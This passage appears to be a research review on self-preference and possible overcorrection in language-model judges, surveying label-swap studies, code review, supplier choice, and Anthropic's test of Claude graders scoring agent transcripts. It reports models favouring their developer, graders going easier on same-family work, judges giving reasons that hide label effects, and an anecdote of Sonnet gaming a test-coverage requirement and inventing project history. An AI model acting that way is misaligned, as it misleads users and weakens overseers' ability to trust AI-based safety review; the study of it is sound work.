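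The sample of ten titles is too small to support finer distinctions. Switching a judge's choice on one title moves a share by ten points, so ChatGPT's drop amounts to about half a title. A figure such as 1.34% can't come from ten votes, so the judges probably voted several times on each title, but the paper doesn't report the number of repeats or any confidence intervals.

Voting exaggerates the effect of the names too. The ratings moved in the same directions as the votes, but by at most 12 points out of 100, and mostly for informativeness. A slight drop in a post's rating can make it lose a close contest.

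Saraf and colleagues also claim that, under the first set of false labels, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own, but the paper's examples contradict this. Gemini gave most of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave most of its to posts labelled "ChatGPT". In both cases the judge had written the posts it chose, so the examples fit a preference for its own writing better than a preference for its own name.

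Gemini models don't all score their own work harshly, either. In the Visa study, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave work labeled as its own much higher scores than its peers did.

### The same code under different names

In a small code-review experiment from 2026, a researcher changed only a tag on each program naming its submitter. The reviewers were three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They saw 63 short Python programs, each in a correct version and a version with one planted bug, and had to decide whether to merge the code into a project or test it first. The researcher measured the probability each reviewer assigned to merging, averaged over the two versions.

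Under the instructions, a test takes 3 minutes and merging a bug loses 2 hours, so merging without testing makes sense only when the chance of a bug is below 3/120, or 2.5%. Half the programs contained a bug, so a reviewer that became more cautious was unfair only if it was more cautious about one name than another.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was less willing to merge whenever the label named anyone. The label "an external assistant" lowered the probability of merging the most, by 0.20, although it carries no reputation. Among the model families, gpt-oss was most lenient with OpenAI's names and harshest on Gemma's, which changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. If an experiment had compared only OpenAI's names with no label, gpt-oss would have looked self-critical, as Llama 4 Maverick did under anonymous labels.

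Qwen did the reverse. With instructions in English, an invented name raised its probability of merging by 0.077 compared with no label, the names of other models it recognised raised it by 0.100 on average, and "Claude Opus 4.6" raised it by 0.189. Names from Qwen's own family raised it by only about 0.04, less than an invented name did. That was 0.056 below the average for the other recognised names (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.062), and Qwen's family ranked last of the twelve.

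This is the weaker form of compensatory rigour described earlier, but it did not hold up when the researcher translated the instructions and left the code and tag unchanged. Qwen's own family did 0.005 better than the other known names in Polish, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.011 worse in Chinese. Training could make a judge stricter with its own family in English than in other languages, but the absence of the effect in Polish means it isn't general.

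In the experiment, each of the three reviewers ranked the names consistently, but their rankings did not agree with one another, so the names had no common reputation among them. The correlation between Qwen's and Gemma's rankings in English was 0.15, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.33, and the only correlations clearly different from zero were negative.

This is a weakness in the test for compensatory rigour, because comparing a judge with uninvolved judges removes the effect of reputation only if they all associate the named model with similar ability. If Qwen happened to learn to associate the Qwen name with lower ability than other judges do, the comparison would make it look biased against itself, even though nothing had trained it to avoid favouritism. A researcher could separate reputation from compensatory rigour by asking each judge to rate the named models' abilities and checking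 whether those ratings predict how the labels change its scores.

The experiment has other limitations. The researcher turned off the reviewers' step-by-step reasoning, checked only ten of the 63 programs by hand and had an AI agent check the rest. The reviewers' training data was too old to cover models released in 2025 and 2026, so the effect of "Claude Opus 4.6" probably comes from the name "Claude" and not from anything that model did. The reviewers correctly reported who had submitted the code 99.8% of the time, so they could read the tag, but Qwen may not have connected the name "Qwen" with itself.

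### Names that also reveal a machine or a nationality

A label such as "written by Claude" also identifies the work as machine-written. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich found that this information alone can lower a score. They had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write statements on 24 controversial topics, then rate how far they agreed with each one. Across 192,000 assessments, the prompt either gave no source or named a fictional one, such as a person of a certain nationality or another AI.

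According to UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the four models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when the prompt gave no source. Adding a source reduced this agreement and sometimes eliminated it. Most models agreed slightly less with a text when the prompt attributed it to another AI.

All four models, including the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, the DeepSeek model's agreement fell by as much as 75%. Since the other three models also agreed less, a shared stereotype is a simpler explanation than a Chinese model being biased against its own side. The study measured agreement with opinions, so the drop may be smaller when a judge grades the quality of work.

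Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) reports a similar result for literary style. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of language models whether an original text or an AI's attempt better captured a given style. Both groups' choices depended more on who they thought had written a text than on its quality.

A judge that scores a text lower under its own model's name than under a person's name may be marking down all AI work, not just work from its own family. Telling the two apart also requires the judge's score for the same text under a rival model's name.

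*The Quiet Bundling* had two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, grade 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. It randomly labelled the code as the work of "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer", or left it unlabelled. Claude graded code labelled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally and gave higher grades to code labelled as human. Codex graded code with its own label slightly higher than code labelled "Claude", and code labelled as human a little higher still. If the study had used only the own-company and human labels, both agents would have seemed to grade their own work more harshly.

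### Identical answers and opposite favourites

The best way to control for a company's reputation is to have judges from two companies choose between the same two names, one from each company. A good reputation should help a name with both judges. If judges are instead harsher on their own company to compensate for possible bias, each should favour the other's company.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested this with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.4. The agents received a file with ten questions and four answers to each, and had to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A grader that ignored the labels would choose the answer under each label 25% of the time.

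Claude Code and Codex both preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Between the two stronger models, each agent tended to favour its own company's. On a set of everyday requests, Claude Code favoured the "Claude Opus 3" label and Codex favoured "GPT-4o". On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" in 37% of cases and "GPT-4o" in 26%, while Codex chose the two equally often.

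A shared reputation can't explain why the two agents had opposite preferences on the everyday requests. The researchers also asked the agents to rate the named models' capabilities, and the ratings did not match their choices between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. Each agent's own assessment of ability is therefore a less likely explanation too, to the extent that the ratings reflect that assessment.

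These results are direct evidence against compensatory rigour, though the preference was weaker than the preference for capable models. It may also be less reliable for Codex, since GPT-5.4 showed no preference for OpenAI in the study's other tests. The labels named models several generations older than the graders, so the result concerns preference for a company or family more than for the judge itself.

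The researchers then told the agents to load only the columns that a fair assessment needed. This removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. Both became neutral when the instruction named the question and answer columns. The instructions probably worked by keeping the agents from seeing the labels, so the results don't show whether a judge that sees its own company's name and tries to be fair would overcorrect.

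### Claude leans towards Anthropic, Gemini away from Google

The same researchers also mentioned companies in questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the company. These tests don't involve grading, but they can show whether a model's answers are biased for or against its developer.

In one test, a user considering investing in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In another, the user quotes a tweet sceptical of language models, with a company tagged at the end, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach artificial general intelligence with such models. On the bubble question, Claude was more optimistic when the company was Anthropic, Gemini was slightly less optimistic when it was Google, and GPT was neutral. The tweet question gave similar results for Claude and Gemini.

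The third test asked for research papers that would help someone choose between an interesting job and a better-paid, duller one. When the dull job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting, compared with only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to the move when the user would be joining Anthropic. GPT models again showed no bias, and Gemini again leaned slightly against Google.

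Claude often pointed out the conflict of interest. When the job offer came from Anthropic, Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict in 57.6% of its reasoning summaries, yet its answers in that condition still favoured Anthropic. Compensatory rigour would require a model to overcorrect for the conflict, but Claude didn't correct for it enough.

One reader's informal reanalysis of the published data disputes the evidence from the bubble question. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest probability of a crash when the company was Anthropic, although its maker, Google, competes with Anthropic. Compared with each model's answers when no company was named, Gemini's shift towards Anthropic was most of the size of Claude's. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in Claude's answers also varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. If those wordings are treated as a sample of possible wordings,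 the gap is not statistically significant, because its *t*-statistic is −2.29 and a sample of three requires a magnitude of 4.30.

The researchers accept that three wordings are hardly better than one. They reply that Gemini, in its reasoning, often takes the question to be about the particular company, which explains Gemini's bias but not all of Claude's, and that the tweet and job tests are less open to that reading. This defends the overall result fairly well, but the reanalysis shows that the bubble question alone can't establish that Claude favours its developer.

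Gemini's results are the most consistent sign of a model being less favourable to its own company. Google's reputation doesn't obviously explain this on the bubble question, since the reanalysis found that Claude was about as optimistic when the company was Google as when it was Anthropic. Gemini's reasoning on that question sometimes included Google's particular weaknesses, such as the risk that AI search will reduce its advertising revenue, and the researchers think this largely explains the result. That explanation works less well for the tweet, which mentions the company only in passing. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have a real but slight tendency to be less favourable to Google, but nobody has shown that this tendency lowers the grades Gemini gives to Google's work.

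### Choosing a supplier

Developers also ask models to choose between companies' products, including those of the company that made the model. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish ran more than 5,000 trials in which a model acted as a purchasing assistant for an invented company and had to recommend one of four AI suppliers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese developer Z.ai. In the basic version, the four proposals were identical except for the supplier's name. Both OpenAI models in the test, GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-120b, markedly preferred OpenAI even when the prompt did not say who had made them.

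The order of the proposals also strongly affected the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first supplier on the list 33.22% of the time and the last 37.02%, leaving under 30% for the middle two combined. Pinkowish rotated the order to stop this from favouring any one company. Always listing the judge's own developer second or third could have made a fair judge seem harsh toward that developer.

Lehr and colleagues also found that models favoured themselves when evaluating job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots. So the bias towards their own names in the word-pairing task extended to decisions with practical consequences.

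The software around a model can greatly change how often it favors its own company or itself. In a second experiment in *The Quiet Bundling*, the agents wrote code that needed to call an AI model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software development kit more than 80% of the time when it ran inside Claude Code, but 22% when the researchers used it directly through Anthropic's API. In a third experiment, it had to appoint a model as judge, and the prompt recommended a competitor. It appointed itself 92% of the time inside Claude Code and 7% of the time without it.

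The researchers attribute much of this to instructions that come with Claude Code, including a description of a built-in "skill" for working with Anthropic's software. Claude cited that skill in its reasoning when it rejected the advice to use OpenAI's kit. Someone testing Claude through the API could conclude that it is modest about its company's products, while the same test in Claude Code would suggest strong loyalty. Any claim that a named model is harsh on its own company or model therefore needs to specify the system prompt and tools the model ran with.

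### How Claude grades transcripts labelled "Claude"

Anthropic uses Claude models to review the behaviour of new Claude models before release, so a lenient grader could hide a safety problem. In April 2026, Anthropic described a test for such leniency in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the new model.

The test used invented records of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another company's leading model, and each grader scored how safely the agent had behaved. In fact, a smaller Claude model that was not one of the graders had produced every record, so no grader could be recognising its own work.

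| Grader | Leniency towards records labelled "Claude" |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the system prompt said that the grader was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Under 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

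None of these graders was harsher on records labelled "Claude". Telling Haiku 4.5 that it was Claude made it more lenient towards Claude, which fits what Lehr and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

The near-zero results are harder to interpret, because Anthropic reported only how Claude models graded the records. In other experiments, ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen judges all scored work higher when it was labelled as Claude's. If other companies' models would also score these records as safer under the label "Claude", then a Claude grader that ignores the label responds less favourably to Claude's name than they do. By the measure proposed at the start, that would count as mild compensatory rigour. Giving GPT and Gemini graders the same records and labels would show whether they favour the Claude label here too.

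## Does the label change the wording of the critique as well as the score?

A judge can give the same score under two author labels and still write a harsher critique under one. That would matter to a developer who sends a model's code review back to the model that wrote the code. Labels seem to change what judges write, and judges rarely mention them when explaining a verdict. But no published study appears to have compared how a judge words its critiques of the same work under its own company's name and under a rival's, so the idea that judges write more harshly about their own family's work is untested.

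### What a harsher tone could mean

A "harsher tone" can mean that a critique uses sharper words, that it lists more faults, or that the judge looked harder for faults. These can change separately. "The function doesn't handle empty input yet" and "the function carelessly ignores empty input" report the same fault, but the second is less warm. A critique can also list ten faults politely.

A critique that lists more faults will usually sound more negative, so a researcher measuring warmth has to hold the faults constant as well as the work. Researchers could adapt the method in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which used a model judge to compare 480 statistical analyses with the correct interpretation of the data. One flag marked a changed factual claim, and another marked an analysis that reached essentially the right conclusion but in more positive or negative language than a neutral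 restatement would use. For a critique, the neutral restatement would be a plain list of the same faults. The rater should not see the author label.

Counting the faults a judge reports is easier, but the count depends on both how thoroughly it checks the work and how readily it reports a fault. Planting errors in the work can separate these two effects. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in manuscripts, for example by changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. The study also compared anonymous manuscripts with manuscripts credited to authors at highly ranked institutions.

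Suppose a judge reviews work containing ten planted errors. Under one label, it finds six of them and makes two complaints about sound passages. If it finds eight under another label and still makes two unfounded complaints, it has probably searched more thoroughly. If it finds eight but makes six unfounded complaints, it may just have become quicker to complain. When the judge is an agent that can open files and run tests, a researcher can measure how hard it looked more directly by counting in its log how many of the author's claims it checked.

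### Two critiques of one text

Wang and colleagues print two critiques that GPT-5.1 wrote of the same merchant-risk rationales by Claude. When the prompt named Claude, GPT-5.1 scored the rationales 9.02 and described the writing as "highly polished" and among the clearest from any of the models. When the prompt called the author "Expert 4", it scored them 8.90 and called the writing clear and professional, but said it sometimes lacked the detail of the best rationales.

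The named critique lists one clear fault, the placing of some merchant categories. The anonymous one lists four: missed regulatory details, overgeneralised fraud patterns, too little specific detail and too few numbers. The last complaint is odd, because the instructions for writing the rationales ruled out numerical metrics.

Wang and colleagues note the warmer language but present the two critiques as an illustration, not a measurement. The warmer critique also listed fewer faults and gave a higher score, so the example can't show whether the name made GPT-5.1 look less hard for faults or only led it to justify a higher score. Two critiques by the same judge would probably differ somewhat even under the same label. And because the work belonged to a competitor, the example doesn't show how GPT-5.1 words its criticism of OpenAI's models.

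### Different explanations for the same verdict

The closest study of wording is *Faithful or Fabricated?* by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026). They had five small open-weight models choose between two summaries of a document and explain their choice in two to four sentences. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarising program.

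The researchers then looked only at cases where the judge reached the same verdict with and without labels. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two explanations as

(1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. A distance of 0 means that the embeddings point the same way, and 1 means that they point in opposite directions. The reported averages were between about 0.75 and 0.81 for all the judges.

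Those numbers look too high to be distances. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The same basic prompt gave distances of only 0.14 to 0.18 in another of the paper's tests, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The paper also defines the share of explanations whose distance exceeds some threshold, and the published figures may be that share.

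The explanations did change, though, and random sampling is an unlikely cause because the researchers had set the judges to give deterministic output. The explanations changed about as much under a badge with no information about the author. A small change in the prompt may be enough to make a judge rephrase its explanation, whatever the label means.

Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label it was supposed to favour or to a description of the other label. For all five judges, explanations were more often closer to the other label. The share closer to the favoured label was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.10 or less for the other three. These shares are hard to interpret without the same calculation for explanations written without labels, and they don't measure harshness.

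### Which work the judge checks more closely

A software developer's account from 2026 gives an example of unequal scrutiny. The developer had Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet do the same programming tasks, then had another Opus model, Opus 4.8, grade the results. The grader checked Sonnet's claims against the code and its history, and found that Sonnet had gamed a test-coverage requirement and invented parts of the project's history. It mostly accepted the other Opus model's claims about its work.

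When the developer asked the grader whether it had examined both equally, it said no. That answer is weak evidence, since chatbots often concede when a user challenges them. But when the developer required the same checks on Opus, the checks found similar faults, including a reference to a code change that didn't exist and a documentation file that Opus, like Sonnet, had let go out of date.

This anecdote suggests leniency, which would have been hard to detect from the grader's first report because the faults it listed were real. The cause is uncertain. All three models belong to the Claude family, so the grader was more lenient with a more closely related model, not with the whole family. Opus is also the stronger and more expensive model, which might lead a judge to check Sonnet's work more closely for mistakes. Swapping the names on the two sets of work would have helped separate these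 explanations.

The code-review experiment described earlier gives a more controlled measure of suspicion, since reviewers could choose to test a program instead of merging it. By that measure, neither Qwen nor gpt-oss was consistently more suspicious of its own family's names than of other familiar names.

People seem to read more closely when a label makes them less trusting. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they read answers to health questions. Each answer carried the label "human-authored" or "AI-generated", which was sometimes false. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Readers also fixed their eyes on the answer itself more often under the AI label.

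Eight model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave the same answers higher trust ratings when they were labeled as human-written. To see how the label affected the ratings, the researchers examined attention in six open-weight models. Attention determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. Per token, the label received more attention than the answer, especially when the answer was labeled as human-written.

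Even when each label token gets more attention than each answer token, the answer can still get most of the attention because it is longer. If a label has 5 tokens, an answer has 200, and each label token gets three times as much attention as each answer token, the label gets only about 7% of the attention given to the two together. Sun and colleagues also found that a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]", drew more attention than either real label, so attention is not a measure of trust. They describe the attention results as correlates, not as a causal explanation. They also measured attention as the model produced its rating, after it had already processed the answer, so the results can't show how thoroughly it checked for mistakes.

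The effect of such labels may depend on the task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that the labels biased people more than models when both judged whether arguments were fallacious.

### Reasons that don't mention the label

If a judge explained its verdict fully, its critique would show any effect a label had. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, picking the better text in each pair and giving a brief reason. The researchers added labels such as "human author" and "large language model" to the texts, then swapped them.

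GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when it was labelled human and the second machine-written, and in 62% when the labels were swapped. Gemini's figures were 83% and 61%. The labels therefore changed the choice in at least 16 of GPT-4o's 100 pairs and 22 of Gemini's, and full explanations would have mentioned them at least that often. The judges' reasons never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

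The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to keep the reason brief. A judge could follow them without mentioning the label.

A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that the judges' reasons mentioned source labels at most 2% of the time. Swapping the human and machine labels shifted Gemma 3 27B's choices between stories by 45 percentage points, but only 1.5% of its reasons mentioned the labels.

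Other labels came up more often. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned whether the author was educated in 76% of its reasons. On stories it did so in only 13%, even though the education labels shifted its choices there by 74 points. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices there by only 3 points. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices.

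*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Judges may be more likely to mention a reason that sounds legitimate, and a citation sounds more legitimate than an author's identity.

None of these studies used company names. A company name may make it easier for a model to recognise a conflict of interest. As described earlier, Claude Fable 5 often mentioned such a conflict in its reasoning about jobs at Anthropic. But a judge may compensate for its own company's name even if its critique never mentions the company.

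### The smallest study that would test for harsher critiques

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) ran a large test of own-company labels on recent models, but told the judges to return only a number. He changed the filenames of four documents he had written, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md", and each of three judges scored every version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-6.1 Sol scored documents 0.04 points lower when the filename named its own family rather than a rival, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.10 points lower, while Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.05 points higher.

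Sonnet's small penalty is an average of much larger effects in both directions. Its own family's name lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. If the four documents are treated as a sample, the standard error of Sonnet's average is about 0.30, three times the size of the effect. When Popov repeated the test with texts written by models, he found some preference for the judge's own side. Because the effect varies so much between documents, a study of critiques should use many different works instead of many repeated runs on a few.

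The smallest useful study would need two judges from competing companies, A and B. An uninvolved model would write 200 short programs, and the researchers would plant five errors in each. Each judge would criticise every program twice, in separate conversations, once with the program labelled as A's and once as B's, for a total of 800 critiques. The researchers would also tell each judge in the prompt which model it is.

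Let *N*(*j*, *L*) be the average number of planted errors that judge *j* finds under label *L*. The average effect of a judge's own company's name is

½ × {[*N*(A, A) − *N*(A, B)] − [*N*(B, A) − *N*(B, B)]}.

If A's name has a bad reputation with both judges, both bracketed terms grow by the same amount, so the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Under compensatory rigour, the result should be positive.

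Two hundred programs should be enough to detect a modest effect. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of finding each error, independently of the others. The number it finds in one program then has a variance of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, and so does the estimated effect for one program, which combines four critiques. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.25, or one extra error in every four critiques, at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

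(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2 / 0.25² ≈ 150 programs.

The other 50 allow for labels that affect some programs more than others, as they did with Popov's documents.

The same critiques would provide the other measures. The researchers would first remove any company names. Raters who can't see the labels would then count unfounded complaints and compare the language with a neutral list of the same faults. A third judge, from an uninvolved company, would help show whether a result came from one of the two judges or from both. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 scores and, although critiques are longer, this study needs far fewer of them.

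## Could training on human feedback make a judge overcorrect against its own side?

Training on human feedback could in principle make a judge overcorrect, because it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit, and a habit of modesty might carry over into grading. But no published experiment appears to show this. Research on raters mostly suggests the opposite, and most judges trained this way are either close to neutral or still favour themselves.

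### How the habit could form

Overcorrection could start with the people who compare a chatbot's answers. Suppose a user asks whether the chatbot is better than its competitors. One answer says that it is, and the other says that each has its strengths. If raters prefer the modest answer 60% of the time, then under the logistic formula given earlier, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6.

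Optimisation can then magnify that preference. Developers usually set a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point, with a weight β. The model that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the original odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by

exp[(*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β].

If the two answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the modest answer ends up about 58 times as likely as the boastful one. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a 60% preference could produce a model that is modest nearly every time.

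A habit of modesty learned in conversation would have to carry over to grading. Raters probably see few examples of a model scoring work labelled as its own, so they may never have directly rewarded modesty in that task.

Modesty of this kind would explain why a judge doesn't favour itself, but not why it would mark itself down. One possible reason is that raters notice undeserved self-praise more readily than undeserved self-criticism. Suppose training penalises a judge three times as heavily for each point it overrates its own work as for each point it underrates it. When the judge is unsure of the quality, it minimises its expected penalty by choosing a score with a 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, chance of being too high. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, that score is 0.67 points below its middle estimate. If the penalties for overrating and underrating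 other models' work are equal, the judge would give that work its middle estimate, so the same work would score 0.67 points lower when labelled as the judge's own.

The judge deducts less when it is more certain of the work's quality. If overcorrection arises this way, it should be greatest on subjective work and almost absent where the judge can check the answer.

### The training explanation in the Visa study

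Wang and colleagues offer the most specific explanation based on training. They suggest that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's strict scores may come from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises its own drafts against written principles and then revises them. They think GPT-5.1's scores may come from human feedback that rewards caution and penalises overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which overrated themselves, may have had training that favoured confidence or lacked self-critique.

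The suggestion about Constitutional AI is the more plausible one. In that training, the model criticises its own text, so it might come to associate its own work with finding faults. However, in the version Anthropic published in 2022, the model learns to imitate the revised answers rather than the criticisms, and the criticisms are about harm, not quality.

Another Claude model also behaved differently. In *Beyond the Surface*, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 96.6% of the comparisons it decided, while a panel of outside models preferred them in 88.0%. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Haiku changed its verdict when the answers were swapped in more than 45% of cases, and the 96.6% excludes those cases.

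Human feedback doesn't explain the differences between the judges very well either, because almost every major chatbot developer trains on it. Some raters may reward caution more than others, but the Visa researchers couldn't compare them because they had no access to the training data.

The researchers acknowledge under the heading "Mechanistic Ambiguity" that their data can't establish the cause. They lean towards the explanation that the judge applies a single standard to all work, partly because, as they describe it, Constitutional AI teaches models to assess quality whoever the author is. That would be general strictness rather than overcorrection against the judge's own model family.

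### Do raters reward modesty?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studied how human feedback affects expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure that", and of uncertainty, such as "I think". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and statements with expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Human raters showed no preference for certainty but clearly disliked uncertainty. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while the versions without it did the opposite.

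These results conflict with the idea that human feedback made GPT-5.1 cautious, at least if its raters had similar tastes. They don't show whether raters like modesty, because doubting a fact is different from declining to praise oneself. The reward model scored emphatic statements well below plain ones, so raters might dislike both hedging and boasting. In a direct test, raters would compare answers that differ only in how the chatbot describes itself or its developer.

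Reward training could even have the opposite effect. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) proposes a conjecture called "self is best": because training pushes a model towards high-reward answers, the model may treat any such answer as one it wrote. It would then associate its own work with quality, and labeling an answer as its own might raise the score. But the paper also notes that the conjecture doesn't explain why different models shared an order of preference among one another's answers.

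In the word-pairing test by Lehr and colleagues, models that knew their identity most often gave themselves all the pleasant words and the rival all the unpleasant ones. If the models had a habit of modesty, it should also have appeared in this test.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says Claude should assess Anthropic as candidly and even-handedly as anything else. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, sets a general standard of objectivity. Equal treatment means that a label naming the judge's own model family shouldn't change the score, so a judge that was harsher on its own side to compensate for possible bias would break these rules.

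A developer could still make a judge too harsh on its own models by correcting only for leniency. Suppose a company tests each new judge for leniency towards the company's models, retrains the judge whenever the test finds some, and does nothing when the judge is too strict. Because every test has some error, the company would sometimes correct leniency that wasn't there, and over many rounds the judge could become harsher on the company's models than on others. The test that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview checked for leniency, but the newer graders showed almost no bias, and none was harsher on records labelled "Claude".

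### What the rival explanations predict

A judge's scores for its own model family may also reflect the judge's general strictness, the family's reputation or how familiar the writing looks. A model picks up reputations while learning to predict text, before any human feedback, and other developers' models learn from much of the same text.

The table gives what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Needs an author label? | Depends on post-training? | Only for the judge's own side? | Stronger when the judge seems to be watched? |
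|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | Yes, unless the judge recognises the author | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| General strictness | No | Not necessarily | No | Possibly, but for all work |
| Reputation | Yes, unless the judge recognises the author | No | No, other judges should react too | No |
| Familiarity | No | No | No, any familiar text should benefit | No |

Post-training here means everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF. A base model has had no post-training.

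Unlike the other factors, familiarity normally raises a judge's scores for its own work. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed it as the main cause of self-preference. They had eight early chatbots judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed 42.5% of the time. They measured bias as the difference between these two rates, and GPT-4's, at 0.52, was the largest of the eight.

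The researchers then measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, for the six judges where this was possible. Most of these judges favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

Three small judges, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, undervalued their own answers. Their developers had trained them to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4, which had that training, favoured its own answers most. Overcorrection would produce the opposite pattern, though the three small models were weak and their verdicts may have been close to noise.

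Familiarity can't explain all of the results. Chae and colleagues point out that each of their judges had a characteristic way of choosing story ingredients, so a judge's own selections should have looked the most familiar to it. Yet in blind grading, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the researchers controlled for quality and severity. Familiarity also can't explain why a score changes when only the label changes.

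### Does the effect need a label?

The two strict judges in the Visa study fail this test, since both scored their own work below their peers' average with the names hidden. Neither gave its own work a lower score when the names were shown. Recognising their own style could explain the low blind scores, but the study didn't check for that.

When labels changed scores, they usually did so in the judge's favour. This happened with all ten judges in the story experiment, even though the subjective scoring left plenty of room for overcorrection. Gemini's reputation would explain the fall in its votes for itself at least as well as overcorrection would.

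### Judges before and after post-training

*Beyond the Surface* offers the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Its researchers had judges choose between their own answer and another model's, without labels. To estimate which answer was really better, they took a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and called the result the gold judgment. Their measure, the DBG score, is

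share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share the gold judgment awards to those answers.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, less than the 54.5% it received under the gold judgment, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would seem to favour itself, because the Llama judge awarded it 50.0%.

That negative score is too small to mean much. The judge disagreed with the gold judgment on a quarter of the 500 questions, so the standard error would be about 2.2 points, as large as the effect. Qwen's score was positive, at 2.0 points, when its opponent was a smaller Qwen model. The gold judgment is also only approximate, since it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 questions.

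The comparison most relevant to training is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had a DBG score of 25.6 points, and the post-trained version had a score of 0.2. At first sight, post-training removed nearly all of the model's self-preference. That would fit training that reduces self-preference without overcorrecting, because the score did not fall below zero.

But the base model may have been a poor judge rather than a biased one. If a model's answers deserve to win only 25% of comparisons and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 25 without any bias. The researchers describe the base model's answers as generally worse than the post-trained version's, so poor judging could explain much of its 25.6 score. This explanation is also consistent with the result for the larger Llama 3.1 70B base model, which scored only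 0.4 when it judged its own answers against those of the 8B base model, although it had received no post-training.

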